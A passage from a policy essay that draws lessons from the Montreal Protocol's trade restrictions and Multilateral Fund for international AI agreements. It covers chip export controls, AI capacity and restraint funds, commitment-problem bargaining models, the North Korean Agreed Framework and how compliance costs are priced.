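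That is a plausible way to reconcile the two explanations, but it is an inference from the order of events. The OECD considers it "impossible to disaggregate the relative importance of the various factors". It also says very few developing countries other than Mexico had joined before the London meeting, but about twenty had. At that point the treaty threatened trade restrictions but had no working fund.

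### What the ratification data show

The best statistical evidence concerns the treaty's later amendments. A country that has not ratified an amendment counts as a non-member for the substances that amendment adds, so Article 4 applies to each amendment separately. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, examined whether regional trade agreements affected how quickly countries ratified the four amendments of the 1990s. Some of these agreements require their members to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Protocol.

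Belonging to a trade agreement was associated with a 36–45% higher chance of ratifying the London Amendment in any given year, and a 14–33% higher chance for the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. Ozone clauses in trade agreements were associated with a further increase of 22–30% for London and 34–180% for Copenhagen. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that governments ratified sooner to protect their gains from freer trade.

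This supports Barrett's view that access to markets matters, but it cannot show that trade mattered more than money. One version of the analysis controls for whether a country qualified as a developing country under Article 5, and another for fixed differences between countries, but neither measures the grants a country received. The study also leaves out ratification of the original Protocol, because most countries had joined before the first ozone clauses appeared in 1994. It therefore provides no evidence about why China, India and Korea joined when they did.

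Slow ratification suggests that the threat of trade restrictions had limits. Developing countries took almost eight years on average to ratify the London Amendment and about as long to ratify the Copenhagen Amendment. Rich countries took 4 to 5.5 years. Many governments evidently thought they could risk losing some trade for a while, perhaps because each amendment covered only a few chemicals.

### Chips and markets in an AI agreement

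In an AI agreement, the nearest equivalent to CFCs would be advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and the nearest equivalent to refrigerators would be AI services sold abroad. Plans to certify states already propose trade restrictions of this kind. Leakage could make the restrictions credible. If members limited training, developers might move to countries that did not, so members would gain by keeping chips out of those countries. Chip sellers would lose revenue, so exporting states would need a reason to keep enforcing the restrictions. One option, modelled on the Protocol's consumption rule, would be to count chips sold to outsiders against the seller's own compute limit. A ban on goods made with AI would probably fail, like the ban on goods made with CFCs, because software or a drug designed with a forbidden model need not carry any trace of it.

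The threat would work best on states in Korea's position, which import their chips and depend on members' markets. It would work poorly on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, though losing customers abroad would still hurt them. China makes chips of its own, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to it since 2022, so threatening to cut off its supply would add little. Lifting those restrictions would amount to a side payment. A long embargo also encourages its target to build a domestic industry, and the chips a country already owns keep running. Poor countries with few data centres would be the easiest to coerce, but they have done least to create the risk, so the case for compensating them is the same as it was for ozone. The leading powers could gain so much from unrestricted AI that only a very severe penalty would outweigh the gains,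 and Barrett's work suggests that governments are least likely to carry out the most severe penalties.

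## The case for an AI or compute fund

Proposals for an international AI fund differ in what they would require of recipient countries. A capacity fund pays for skills, data and computing power so that a poorer country can use AI or develop its own. A restraint fund pays a country for accepting limits, as the Multilateral Fund paid China and India for giving up CFCs. The most detailed plans, including the one from the United Nations, are for capacity funds.

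### The United Nations plan

Supporters of a fund point to how unevenly AI is spread. Only 32 countries host specialised AI data centres, and Africa and Latin America together have about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*. In September 2024 a UN panel of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, proposed a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". Governments then asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to work out ways to finance AI capacity through voluntary contributions.

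Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). It argues that private investors will not fill the gap in the poorest countries, where electricity and internet connections are unreliable and returns are too low for the risk. It also argues that countries need some technical ability of their own to write sensible AI rules and help negotiate international standards.

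The plan sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI expertise or equipment (tier 0) to those that train their own large models (tier 4). A Global Fund for AI would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend two to four years helping a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1. A tier 1 country typically has some computing equipment in a university or government institute, a small pool of specialists, and trial projects in fields such as health and farming.

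Governments and foundations would provide most of the money. Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions, which would bring in $100 million to $500 million for every $1 trillion in transactions. The precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. Creditors could also cancel part of a country's debt if the country invested the same amount in AI.

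In return, a recipient would adopt a national AI strategy, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. It might also have to reach agreed milestones before it received more money. For debt relief, the suggested milestones include training a set number of specialists and installing a minimum amount of computing power. The plan would not limit what recipients do with AI, apart from a general reference to "shared normative commitments". Recipients would have representatives on the steering committee, but unlike the Multilateral Fund, the plan does not guarantee them half the votes.

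At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres asked for $3 billion, the top of the range (UN Geneva, 2026). By July, more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute to a separate UN-supported network for sharing AI expertise (Global Issues, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*, 2026).

The UN brought its work on AI funding closer to its work on safety at a summit in Barbados in November 2026. Guterres called on governments to begin talks on common safety measures, testing, and independent oversight of advanced models. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists "support so that every country can put them into practice" as part of this framework. Such support would resemble the Montreal bargain's funding for compliance costs. But Guterres presented the fund as a way to reduce inequality between countries,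 and did not make money conditional on joining the framework. At the same summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed making access to markets conditional on agreement to a set of AI security principles, which is closer to the ozone treaty's trade restrictions than to its fund.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will do much of the fundraising. The United States may be hard to persuade. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

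Curl (2024) argues in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* that an international AI body will probably have to make decisions that upset the United States or China, and that either could respond by withholding voluntary contributions. Any fund that relies on such contributions would face the same risk. Curl therefore wants compulsory contributions to cover the core work, with each member paying roughly in proportion to what it gains. The International Maritime Organization, for example, charges members according to the size of their merchant fleets. An AI fund could charge by share of the world's AI chips, which would make the United States and China the main payers.

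### What existing funds can teach

The fullest study of how to design a capacity fund is *Financing the AI Triad* by Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Financing the AI Triad* compares nine existing funds, including the GEF, the Green Climate Fund, the Adaptation Fund, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The researchers chose funds from different fields, reasoning that a feature shared by successful health and climate funds might also work for AI.

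Velasco and colleagues found two common ways for funds to fail. Narrow interests may capture a fund, and its income may swing sharply if it depends on a few donors. They therefore recommend that no contributor hold more than 20% of the votes, that donors replenish the fund every three to five years, and that the fund keep a year's worth of planned payments in reserve.

Under the procedure proposed by Velasco and colleagues, a government would first prepare an investment plan covering data, algorithms and compute. Independent experts and a board would review it and usually release enough money for the first 12 months. Later payments would depend on results. Velasco and colleagues also suggest financing basic infrastructure partly through loans to governments.

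The Multilateral Fund is not among the nine cases, though it already meets some of these standards. It has a three-year budget, and each of the 14 members of its Executive Committee has one vote, or about 7% of the total. Leaving it out makes sense for a study of how to build AI capacity, but the study therefore offers little evidence on whether a reluctant state will accept limits in exchange for money. Velasco and colleagues also describe their design rules as hypotheses, because AI funds are too new to have a record.

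Other capacity funds are already operating or planned. Governments, foundations and technology companies launched Current AI in Paris in 2025 with $400 million for public datasets and open-source tools. In Kigali the same year, African leaders proposed a $60 billion fund to invest in research, start-ups and infrastructure. Guterres warns in his report that several such announcements do not clearly identify their source of money. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggests a voluntary trust fund or credit scheme, linked to shared computing facilities.

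### Payment for accepting limits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) comes closer to the Montreal model. It uses "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to spread the gains from AI internationally. Leading AI states and companies could share computing power, data, access to their models, or part of their profits. One option is to give these benefits only to countries that join a safety agreement and follow its rules. The paper compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers.

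One argument for a fund is that countries with smaller AI industries may stay out of an agreement because they fear it will hold those industries back. Some may also take risks to catch up with the leaders if they expect the winner to take most of the gains. With a credible promise to share those gains, a country would lose less by falling behind, so it may do better by cutting its own AI investment and taking the shared benefits.

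Suppose a country has a 10% chance of winning a race worth $1,000 billion, and taking part costs $60 billion. Racing is worth $40 billion on average. A promise of 5% of the winner's gains is worth $50 billion if the country is sure to receive it, so it should accept and stop racing. But if it sees only a 70% chance that the winner will pay, the promise is worth $35 billion and the country should keep racing. The contingency clause in the ozone treaty tried to reduce this same commitment problem. The example leaves out military and political power, which may matter more to a government than the money.

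Dennis and colleagues warn that some kinds of sharing could intensify a race. In the same example, suppose the leader shares technology instead of profits, and this raises the other country's chance of winning from 10% to 12%. Racing would then be worth $60 billion to that country, more than the $50 billion promise, so it would have an incentive to take the technology and then break the agreement.

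*International Agreements on AI Safety* also considers AI resources and technology as a way to attract countries that are not at the forefront of AI, along with joint research and trade restrictions. The treaty it recommends would require audits of all models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. If government AI safety institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would need both the United States and China as members to be effective, but the offer of AI resources and technology is not meant to attract either country.

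Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes that a regulator cap the total compute available for high-stakes training and auction permits to use it, much as the European Union auctions permits to emit carbon dioxide. Developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. If a training run uses 100 units of compute and permits cost $1 million each, a careful developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need 80 permits and pay $80 million, while a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need 150 and pay $150 million. The revenue could fund auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

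This plan limits frontier AI and raises money for poorer countries, but the two parts are only loosely connected. The limits apply to developers, and Christoph does not say that a country must accept any limits to receive the money. The revenue also depends on continued frontier training. A tighter cap might raise more money for a while by pushing up the price of permits, but a complete pause would leave no permits to auction, so a fund that had to pay countries during a pause would need another source of income.

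| Plan | What it would pay for | Who would pay | What recipients would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Skills, data, models and basic compute | Governments, foundations and companies, voluntarily | A national strategy and progress towards milestones |
| Velasco and colleagues | Data, algorithms and compute | A mix of donors and lenders | A national investment plan and results |
| Christoph | Auditing and testing | AI developers, through permits | No stated obligation |
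| Dennis and colleagues (conditional option) | AI resources, access to models or a share of profits | Leading AI states and companies | Membership of a safety agreement and compliance with it |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | AI resources and technology | Leading AI states | Membership of a treaty that requires audits and pauses |

Only the last two of these five plans link payment to accepting limits, and in both, payment is one incentive that negotiators might use. The Multilateral Fund, by contrast, had a budget, a formula for dividing contributions and a rule about which costs it would cover.

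The capacity funds would also pay different kinds of countries than the ozone fund did. Donors wanted China and India in the ozone treaty because their CFC industries were large and growing. The closest equivalents in AI would be countries that could soon train frontier models. The UN plan would place these countries in tiers 3 and 4, but its proposed fund is for tiers 0 and 1, the countries least able to build such models.

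A capacity fund could still support a treaty if it gave grants only to members, as the GEF does with parties to the relevant convention. That would give poorer countries a reason to join, and their membership would help stop developers from moving there to escape limits elsewhere. The grants would be a much weaker incentive for a country seriously seeking to develop frontier AI.

### Money or compute

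A fund could also compensate countries with compute, either by delivering chips or by giving them remote access to a data centre. Remote access is easy to measure because, as Christoph points out, cloud companies already track use by the GPU-hour (one hour on one graphics processing unit, the main type of AI chip). It is also easy to stop. Curl includes compute among the benefits that an international AI body could suspend when members do not pay their fees, and a restraint fund could likewise suspend access for a member that broke its limits. It would be much harder to recover cash that a government had already spent or chips that it had already installed.

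The ability to withdraw compute is less attractive to recipients. A donor could cut off access during an unrelated dispute or because it lost interest. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around shared benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if a leading AI state withdraws them. Regional facilities might reduce that danger. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared pools of GPUs backed by governments, businesses and foundations, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). If an international body ran such a pool, no single donor could switch it off, though the host country might still be able to seize the equipment.

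Compute can also lose value quickly, depending on what the recipient wants it for. Velasco and colleagues note that achieving a given AI capability takes less compute over time, while developers at the frontier use exponentially more. A fixed number of chips could therefore run a better translation or medical service each year, even as its owner fell further behind the leaders. If the world's total compute doubled every year, a country that gave up frontier development in exchange for a fixed pool equal to 1% of the total would hold only 0.125% after three years. Negotiators could promise a share of the world's compute instead of a number of chips, but donors would then have to keep buying more. A recipient of money can at least choose the newest equipment when it spends the grant.

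Misuse is a more serious problem for a restraint fund. The ozone fund paid for substitutes for CFCs, whereas a compute fund would hand out the main input to the activity that the treaty limits. Even a fairly small pool could provide enough compute to exceed the strictest proposed limits. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* reports an estimate that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year, or about 285 chips running around the clock. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for training on a high-end chip, the total is about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists four proposals, which would regulate models trained with more than 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations respectively. One training run that used the whole continent's supply for a year would exceed the first three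 limits.

By the same estimate, compute might be a small part of a capacity fund's budget. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, Africa's yearly need would cost $7.5 million. Even if the true need is many times greater, most of a $3 billion fund would be left for training people, collecting data and improving electricity and internet connections, none of which compute credits can pay for.

Donors may prefer to give compute because their own companies sell it. Guterres's report suggests that companies could offer services at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets and skilled workers. Such a deal may benefit both sides, but as a side payment it is worth only the discount, minus whatever the recipient gives up. Dennis and colleagues mention that donors might require a country to use only one company's cloud services, or forbid it to develop competing models. The South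 Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from an organisation of developing countries, favours open-source AI partly to avoid dependence on a single supplier. Access to ordinary commercial models would be an even weaker incentive, since Dennis and colleagues found that the leading chatbots were already available in most countries in January 2025.

A restraint fund could provide both cash, for inspectors, training and electricity, and compute. It could supply the compute remotely in monthly instalments, so that it could cut off a country that broke the agreement. To prevent misuse, the data centre's operator could refuse any job above a set size and check whether users were splitting a large training run into smaller ones. The fund would have to lower that size limit as training methods improved, because the same amount of compute would produce a more capable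 model each year.

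## The case that money cannot replace strategic power

A refrigerator factory that stops using CFCs can carry on much as before once the Multilateral Fund has paid for its new machinery. But a state that gives up a source of power loses bargaining strength, and therefore some of its ability to insist on payment.

Because money cannot replace strategic power, a deal can fail even when both sides would gain from it and the payer is rich. An AI fund modelled on the Multilateral Fund might therefore persuade most governments to join, but not the few that can build frontier AI.

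### Why the stronger side may not pay

The theory comes from research on war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reasons that because fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared, some settlement should always suit both of them better. James Fearon, whose 1995 article Powell builds on, had suggested three reasons why states fight anyway: they hide their strength from each other, they want something they cannot divide, or they cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain. Powell argues that the second reason is really a case of the third. Two states could draw lots for an indivisible prize and avoid the destruction of a war, but the loser of the draw might fight anyway.

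That leaves commitment problems as the explanation for wars between states that understand each other well. A state that is about to become much stronger will want better terms when it does, and no court can hold it to the old ones. So its rival may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, examined the case closest to an AI agreement, in which states bargain over something that is itself a source of strength. In his model, one state demands a division of territory each year, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's odds of winning a war depend on how much territory it held the year before.

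A state that loses territory then also loses bargaining power in the next round. Suppose that each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, that a war would cost the conceding state two years' income from the whole territory, and that this state values next year's income at 95% of this year's. If territory had no effect on military strength, the state would concede 10% of the total at once to avoid a war. Because territory does affect strength, it concedes only 0.5% a year and takes twenty years to give up the same 10%.

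Fearon's two states never fight, provided that small transfers of territory cause only small changes in the odds of winning a war. But in this example the weaker side keeps conceding territory until it has nothing left. When extra territory adds less to a state's strength, the concessions tend to stop near an equal split.

War becomes possible when a small concession, such as handing over a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in the odds of winning. The state that gained the pass would like to promise not to exploit it, but would have a strong incentive to break the promise. Powell finds that the jump must be fairly large if war permanently destroys part of what the states are dividing. For example, if war destroys a fifth of it, the odds have to move by at least 25 percentage points before war is certain.

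Some writers expect advanced AI to cause a jump of this kind. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's 1995 argument to states competing to build superintelligence, and concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds.

### A deal worth 600

An invented example shows what this means for side payments. Two states, A and B, can divide 100 a year between them. If they fail to agree, each can secure 40 alone, and their rivalry wastes the other 20. A wants B to give up a capability. If B does, from the next year B could secure only 10 alone, and A could secure 70.

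| Yearly result | No deal | B gives up the capability, A pays nothing | B gives up the capability, A pays 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Wasted | 20 | 0 | 0 |

If B gave up the capability, its fallback would drop to 10 a year, and it would need another 30 a year to be as well off as before. A could pay that and still be 20 better off than with no deal. But A would no longer have a reason to pay, because B's only alternative would be to settle for 10. B expects this, so it keeps the capability, and the two states continue to waste 20 a year.

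A could instead pay everything in advance. At a discount rate of 5%, a loss of 30 a year that starts next year and never ends is worth 30 ÷ 0.05 = 600, or six years' worth of everything the two states have to divide. A would still come out ahead if it could raise the money, since 50 more a year is worth 1,000. But then A could not trust the deal, because B could take the 600, restart its programme and go back to securing 40 a year.

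Powell calculates the most that a state in A's position can credibly promise. This year it can hand over the full 100. In later years it can promise only 30 a year, which is what remains after it takes the amount it could secure alone. The offer is worth 100 + 30 ÷ 0.05 = 700. Keeping the capability is worth 40 + 40 ÷ 0.05 = 840 to B, so A's best credible offer is 140 too low.

In general, a deal fails if

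F′ − F > T − (F + G)

where T is the value of everything the two states can divide, F and G are what A and B can secure alone today, and F′ is what A could secure alone from next year if B gave up the capability. All four are totals over time in today's money. The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is what the states save by agreeing. Here the shift is 1,400 − 840 = 560, and the saving is 2,100 − 1,680 = 420.

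A smaller shift would allow a deal. If B's fallback fell only to 20 and A's rose to 60, A could credibly offer up to 100 + 40 ÷ 0.05 = 900, which is more than B needs. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay find the same pattern in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, using a model with cash transfers. Payments can compensate for a moderate shift in power. A larger shift leads the states to a wasteful agreement, and if the shift is large enough, no peaceful agreement is possible.

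When power is not shifting, side payments work much better in the same model. If the states know each other's alternatives and can pay freely, they choose the policy worth most to them jointly, and their relative power affects only the size of the payment. Kennard and colleagues cite a trade dispute in which the United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year so that it could keep subsidising American cotton farmers. Taking the money did not leave Brazil less able to object if the payments stopped, but a state that had dismantled its frontier AI programme would be in a weaker position to do so.

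### Falling behind a rival

These models assume that a state cares only about what it receives itself. Governments also care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. In the example, a payment of 30 a year leaves B with the same 40 a year as before, but A now has 60 and could spend the extra 20 on weapons. To stay level with A, B would need a payment of 40 a year, which raises the advance payment from 600 to 800. A would still gain from the deal at that price, so relative gains make an agreement more expensive without necessarily ruling it out.

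Even if side payments equalized the two states' incomes, B might still be weaker, because it might be unable to buy anything that offsets A's frontier AI. Kennard and colleagues mention the view that side payments can balance the gains from an agreement, but in their model neither state has a stake in how well the other does, so their results do not answer this objection.

A could try to offer B power instead of money, for example by sharing technology. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, describes a case where the prospect of sharing technology helped to prevent a deal. Between 1983 and 1985, France and West Germany discussed building a fighter aircraft together. French officials feared that the West Germans would use what they learned to compete with France for export customers. The French would not accept an equal partnership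 without a substantial side payment, and the talks failed.

Urpelainen also shows why it is hard to direct compensation to the states that need it. In his model, some states become much more dependent on an agreement than others, and only those states know who they are. States have a reason to exaggerate their losses, as they do with the cost of complying, but here they may do so to avoid paying as well as to be paid. Sometimes the more vulnerable state ends up paying the less vulnerable one. In an AI negotiation, a government could similarly exaggerate its losses by claiming that its laboratories were close to a breakthrough. Urpelainen notes that states usually avoid the problem by choosing a shallower agreement.

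### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In the 1990s the United States tried to compensate a hostile state, North Korea, for giving up a source of strategic power. North Korea had a small nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, two larger ones under construction, and a plant that could extract plutonium for bombs from used fuel. In the *Agreed Framework* (PA-X Peace Agreements Database, 1994), signed on 21 October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze these facilities within a month and let international inspectors monitor them. The United States promised to arrange for new reactors less suited to making weapons, with a target date of 2003, and for deliveries of heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, until the first reactor was ready.

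The oil was meant to "offset the energy foregone" because of the freeze, which is close to the Multilateral Fund's rule of agreed incremental cost. But the frozen facilities could also have given North Korea nuclear weapons, which oil could not replace. The agreement offered political benefits for that loss, including formal assurances against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons, lower trade barriers and eventually an exchange of ambassadors.

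The negotiators also arranged the steps to limit how much each side had to trust the other. North Korea did not have to finish dismantling its old reactors until the new ones were complete. The United States and its partners could withhold key nuclear components until North Korea had accepted full inspections. Meanwhile, the used fuel, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs, stayed in North Korea.

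The promise to pay was vague. KEDO, the international consortium that carried out the agreement, says the United States agreed to "finance and construct" the reactors, but the agreement says only that the United States would "make arrangements" for them. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Second Anniversary of the U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Accord*, President Bill Clinton added a letter promising to seek the money, subject to the approval of Congress, if the consortium did not provide it.

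Oil deliveries soon fell behind. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1997), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that KEDO had bought less than 20% of the oil due by October 1997 and could not afford the rest. South Korea and Japan were supposed to pay most of the estimated $4 billion for the reactors, but by April 1997 they had contributed about $38 million. The United States had lifted a few sanctions in January 1995 and did not plan to ease trade restrictions further until North Korea made progress on other American concerns.

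The annual oil bill also rose, from about $30 million in 1995 to over $100 million (Congressional Research Service, 2002). KEDO did not formally invite bids to build the reactors until 1998, according to Wikipedia's *Agreed Framework*, and in May of that year North Korea threatened to resume its nuclear research. The Congressional Research Service (2001) put the likely completion date well beyond 2010. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* gives 2008 as the earliest date for the first reactor and attributes the delays to strained relations, especially after North Korea tested a long-range missile in 1998.

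In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly developing uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. KEDO suspended the oil the next month. In December North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen facilities and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

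This history counts against the strongest version of the argument, that money can never buy restraint over a source of power. Carnegie Endowment (1998) judged that the deal had achieved its most important purpose, freezing the known nuclear programme. The freeze lasted eight years. Even after the deal collapsed, North Korea never resumed work on the two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for several weapons a year.

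But North Korea never gave up its capability either. When the oil stopped, it could respond within weeks, so in the example's terms its fallback stayed close to 40. The Agreed Framework therefore shows that payment can help to buy a pause, but provides little evidence about whether payment can buy a permanent surrender. It also cannot show whether prompt payment would have saved the deal. North Korea may have started enriching uranium because it doubted that the reactors would ever arrive, or because it meant to keep a route to the bomb whatever it received.

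A payer can also break its promise while the other side keeps to the deal. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) recounts that the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors had verified that Iran was complying. Iran later cut back its compliance, which it could do only because it still had a nuclear programme to expand.

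### Ways around the problem

The argument is weak for most countries. A state with no realistic prospect of building frontier AI gives up almost no power by promising not to build it. If its fallback dropped by 1 a year instead of 30, the advance payment would be 20 instead of 600. Such a state may worry more about relying on shared AI benefits that a leading state could withdraw. Urpelainen describes a similar fear about Canada's 1988 trade agreement with the United States. Opponents feared that once Canadian industry had adapted to the agreement, the United States could extract concessions by threatening to cancel it.

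For a state that does have power to lose, staged payment would reduce the risk. Fearon's result suggests this works best when the state can hand over its capability in small pieces. In the example, B could disarm in thirty steps, each lowering its fallback by 1 and earning it 20 on delivery. If A stopped paying, B would lose at most one instalment and keep the rest of its capability. Chips suit this approach because a government can place them under seal or ship them abroad in batches. A single step that, like the mountain pass, ended a state's capability all at once, in this case its ability to train frontier models, would be harder to price.

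Staging does less to protect A, because B could still restart after the last instalment. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as about four months. Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have met its conditions, could protect A as well. At 5% interest, a fund of 600 earns 30 a year. The trustee could pay that income to B as long as inspectors confirmed B was complying, and return the 600 to A if B restarted.

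This solves the problem in theory, but A would have to raise the full 600 at the start, and both sides would need a trustee that neither could pressure. Western governments froze much of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022, so states know that money held abroad is not always safe. And if frontier AI made A strong enough to dictate terms, A might demand that B hand the yearly income back.

Shared control addresses the source of the problem by preserving B's fallback. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes proposals in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. A could not exploit B's restraint if B could switch off A's data centres. But as a precaution, the paper assumes that this technology will not be in place and that concern for reputation would then be the main reason to comply.

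A security guarantee, in which a third state promises to defend B, could also support B's fallback. This might reassure a middle-sized country with a powerful ally, but it would do little for the United States or China, since no stronger state exists to protect either.

Mutual restraint is the best answer for two rivals of similar strength. If A and B both give up the capability and their fallbacks stay equal, neither can exploit the other, and they can share the 20 they were wasting without any side payment. Keeping the fallbacks equal is difficult, however. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a freeze would require China to accept second place and the United States to stop extending its lead. Even under a limit on training compute, models would keep improving, perhaps faster in one country than in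 the other.

Finally, frontier AI may be dangerous to the state that builds it, in which case the state would lose less by giving it up. Suppose B thinks there is a 25% chance that its own programme would end in a disaster that wiped out all its gains. B's 40 a year is then worth 30, and the advance payment falls from 600 to 400. At a 75% chance, B would need no payment. But if A carried on, B would still be exposed to a disaster caused by A's systems, so this reply is much stronger when both stop.

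Fear of nuclear war persuaded governments to accept inspections that they might otherwise have refused as too costly or intrusive, but it didn't persuade the United States or the Soviet Union to give up their arsenals.

For AI, the evidence supports offering money mainly to states that are far from the frontier, whose losses are mostly costs that a fund can cover. Staged payments and escrow might make compensation work for countries that could catch up in a few years, if they can give up their capability gradually and trust whoever holds the money.

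An agreement between the United States and China would need matching limits that each side could verify, and each would want to be able to resume development quickly if the other cheated. A fund could pay for inspections or compensate one side for giving up somewhat more chips than the other. But being able to resume quickly would also make the agreement easy to leave, so it would be more likely to produce a pause, as the Agreed Framework did, than a permanent end to the race.

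## Whether the cost of compliance can be defined and priced

Before a fund can cover a country's costs, donors and recipients have to agree on what those costs are. Article 10 of the Montreal Protocol leaves the parties to define the "agreed incremental costs" that the Multilateral Fund must meet. By the end of 2025 the fund had approved 10,363 projects worth $4.38 billion, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The Global Environment Facility applied the same principle to climate change and biodiversity, with much less success.

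### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

In 1992, the parties defined the cost of compliance by listing expenses. UNEP's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* has separate entries for companies that make the chemicals, companies that use them in manufacturing, and owners of finished equipment.

A company that makes CFCs can claim the cost of converting its plant, including new machinery, patents and royalties (which later caused disputes), retraining, and research to adapt the technology to local conditions. If the plant has to close early and nothing replaces it, the fund can pay for the lost capacity. It can also pay for imported substitutes and for new plants to make substitutes, up to the capacity the country has lost. A refrigerator manufacturer can claim similar conversion costs. Equipment owners can claim the cost of replacing equipment before it wears out, and the fund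 also pays for collecting and recycling old refrigerants.

Substitutes often cost more to use, and the extra operating cost may continue for as long as the factory runs. The fund pays it only for a transition period. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995) gives the rules that the fund's Executive Committee made in 1994 and 1995. Most makers of rigid foam could claim up to two years of extra operating costs. Refrigerator makers could claim six months or a year of these costs, or a flat 10% of their conversion costs instead.

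For portable fire extinguishers, the Committee temporarily cut the period from four years to six months to encourage companies to switch. A shorter period helps a company whose new process is cheaper to run, because the fund deducts fewer months of savings from the company's grant.

### The rules that limit the bill

Under the 1992 list, a project should use the most cost-effective and efficient option, though the fund must also consider the country's industrial strategy. Reviewers check that no expense appears twice, and they deduct savings case by case. The Committee has also added rules against paying for avoidable upgrades, such as a larger or faster machine than the switch requires. In 1995 it stopped paying to convert capacity installed after late July of that year, so that nobody could build a CFC factory and then claim a grant to convert it.

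A company's grant is also reduced if it exports more than 10% of its output to industrialised countries. The percentage cut is the export percentage minus ten, so a company that exports 30% loses 20% of its grant. A company that exports more than 70% gets nothing. Farm and fish products are exempt.

Foreign ownership also affects what the fund pays, because the fund does not cover the share of a factory that belongs to owners from outside the Article 5 countries. UNEP's *Report of the Second Session of the Third Meeting* (1990) records an earlier understanding among the negotiators that the fund would make no distinction between national and international industries. TEAP took 15% off its estimates for manufacturing to allow for foreign ownership.

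The Committee also limits how much it will pay per kilogram. It began to apply these cost-effectiveness limits in 1995, when countries submitted projects that cost more than donors had pledged for the year. By 22 November the fund had $1 million left of the $445 million it had received since its creation. UNEP's totals for the investment projects that the Committee approved in the preceding year work out at about $16.40 per kilogram for refrigeration, $4.70 for foam and $0.90 for halons, with each kilogram weighted by the damage it does to the ozone layer. Because costs differ so much, the Committee sets a separate limit for each industry.

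UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) gives the current limits on the fund's payments relating to HFCs. The limits apply to each kilogram that a factory uses in a year, and the fund pays once.

| Industry | Limit per kg of HFCs | Amount of this that can go to operating costs |
|---|---|---|
| Household refrigerators | $13.76 | $5.75 |
| Commercial refrigeration | $16.50 | $5.50 |
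| Home air conditioners | $13.60 | $7.60 |
| Commercial air conditioners | $15.00 | $7.90 |
| Polyurethane foam | $9.00 | $5.20 |

Small companies spread the price of a machine over fewer kilograms, so their limits are 32% higher in refrigeration and air conditioning and 40% higher in foam.

### A factory's claim

Suppose a foam factory uses 50,000 kilograms of CFCs a year. Conversion costs $600,000, of which $100,000 is for an upgrade that the factory does not need in order to give up CFCs. The substitute adds $60,000 to operating costs during the transition period. The fund rejects the upgrade and accepts costs of $500,000 + $60,000 = $560,000. If a company from an industrialised country owns 25% of the factory, the fund pays the other 75%, which is $420,000, or $8.40 per kilogram of annual CFC use.

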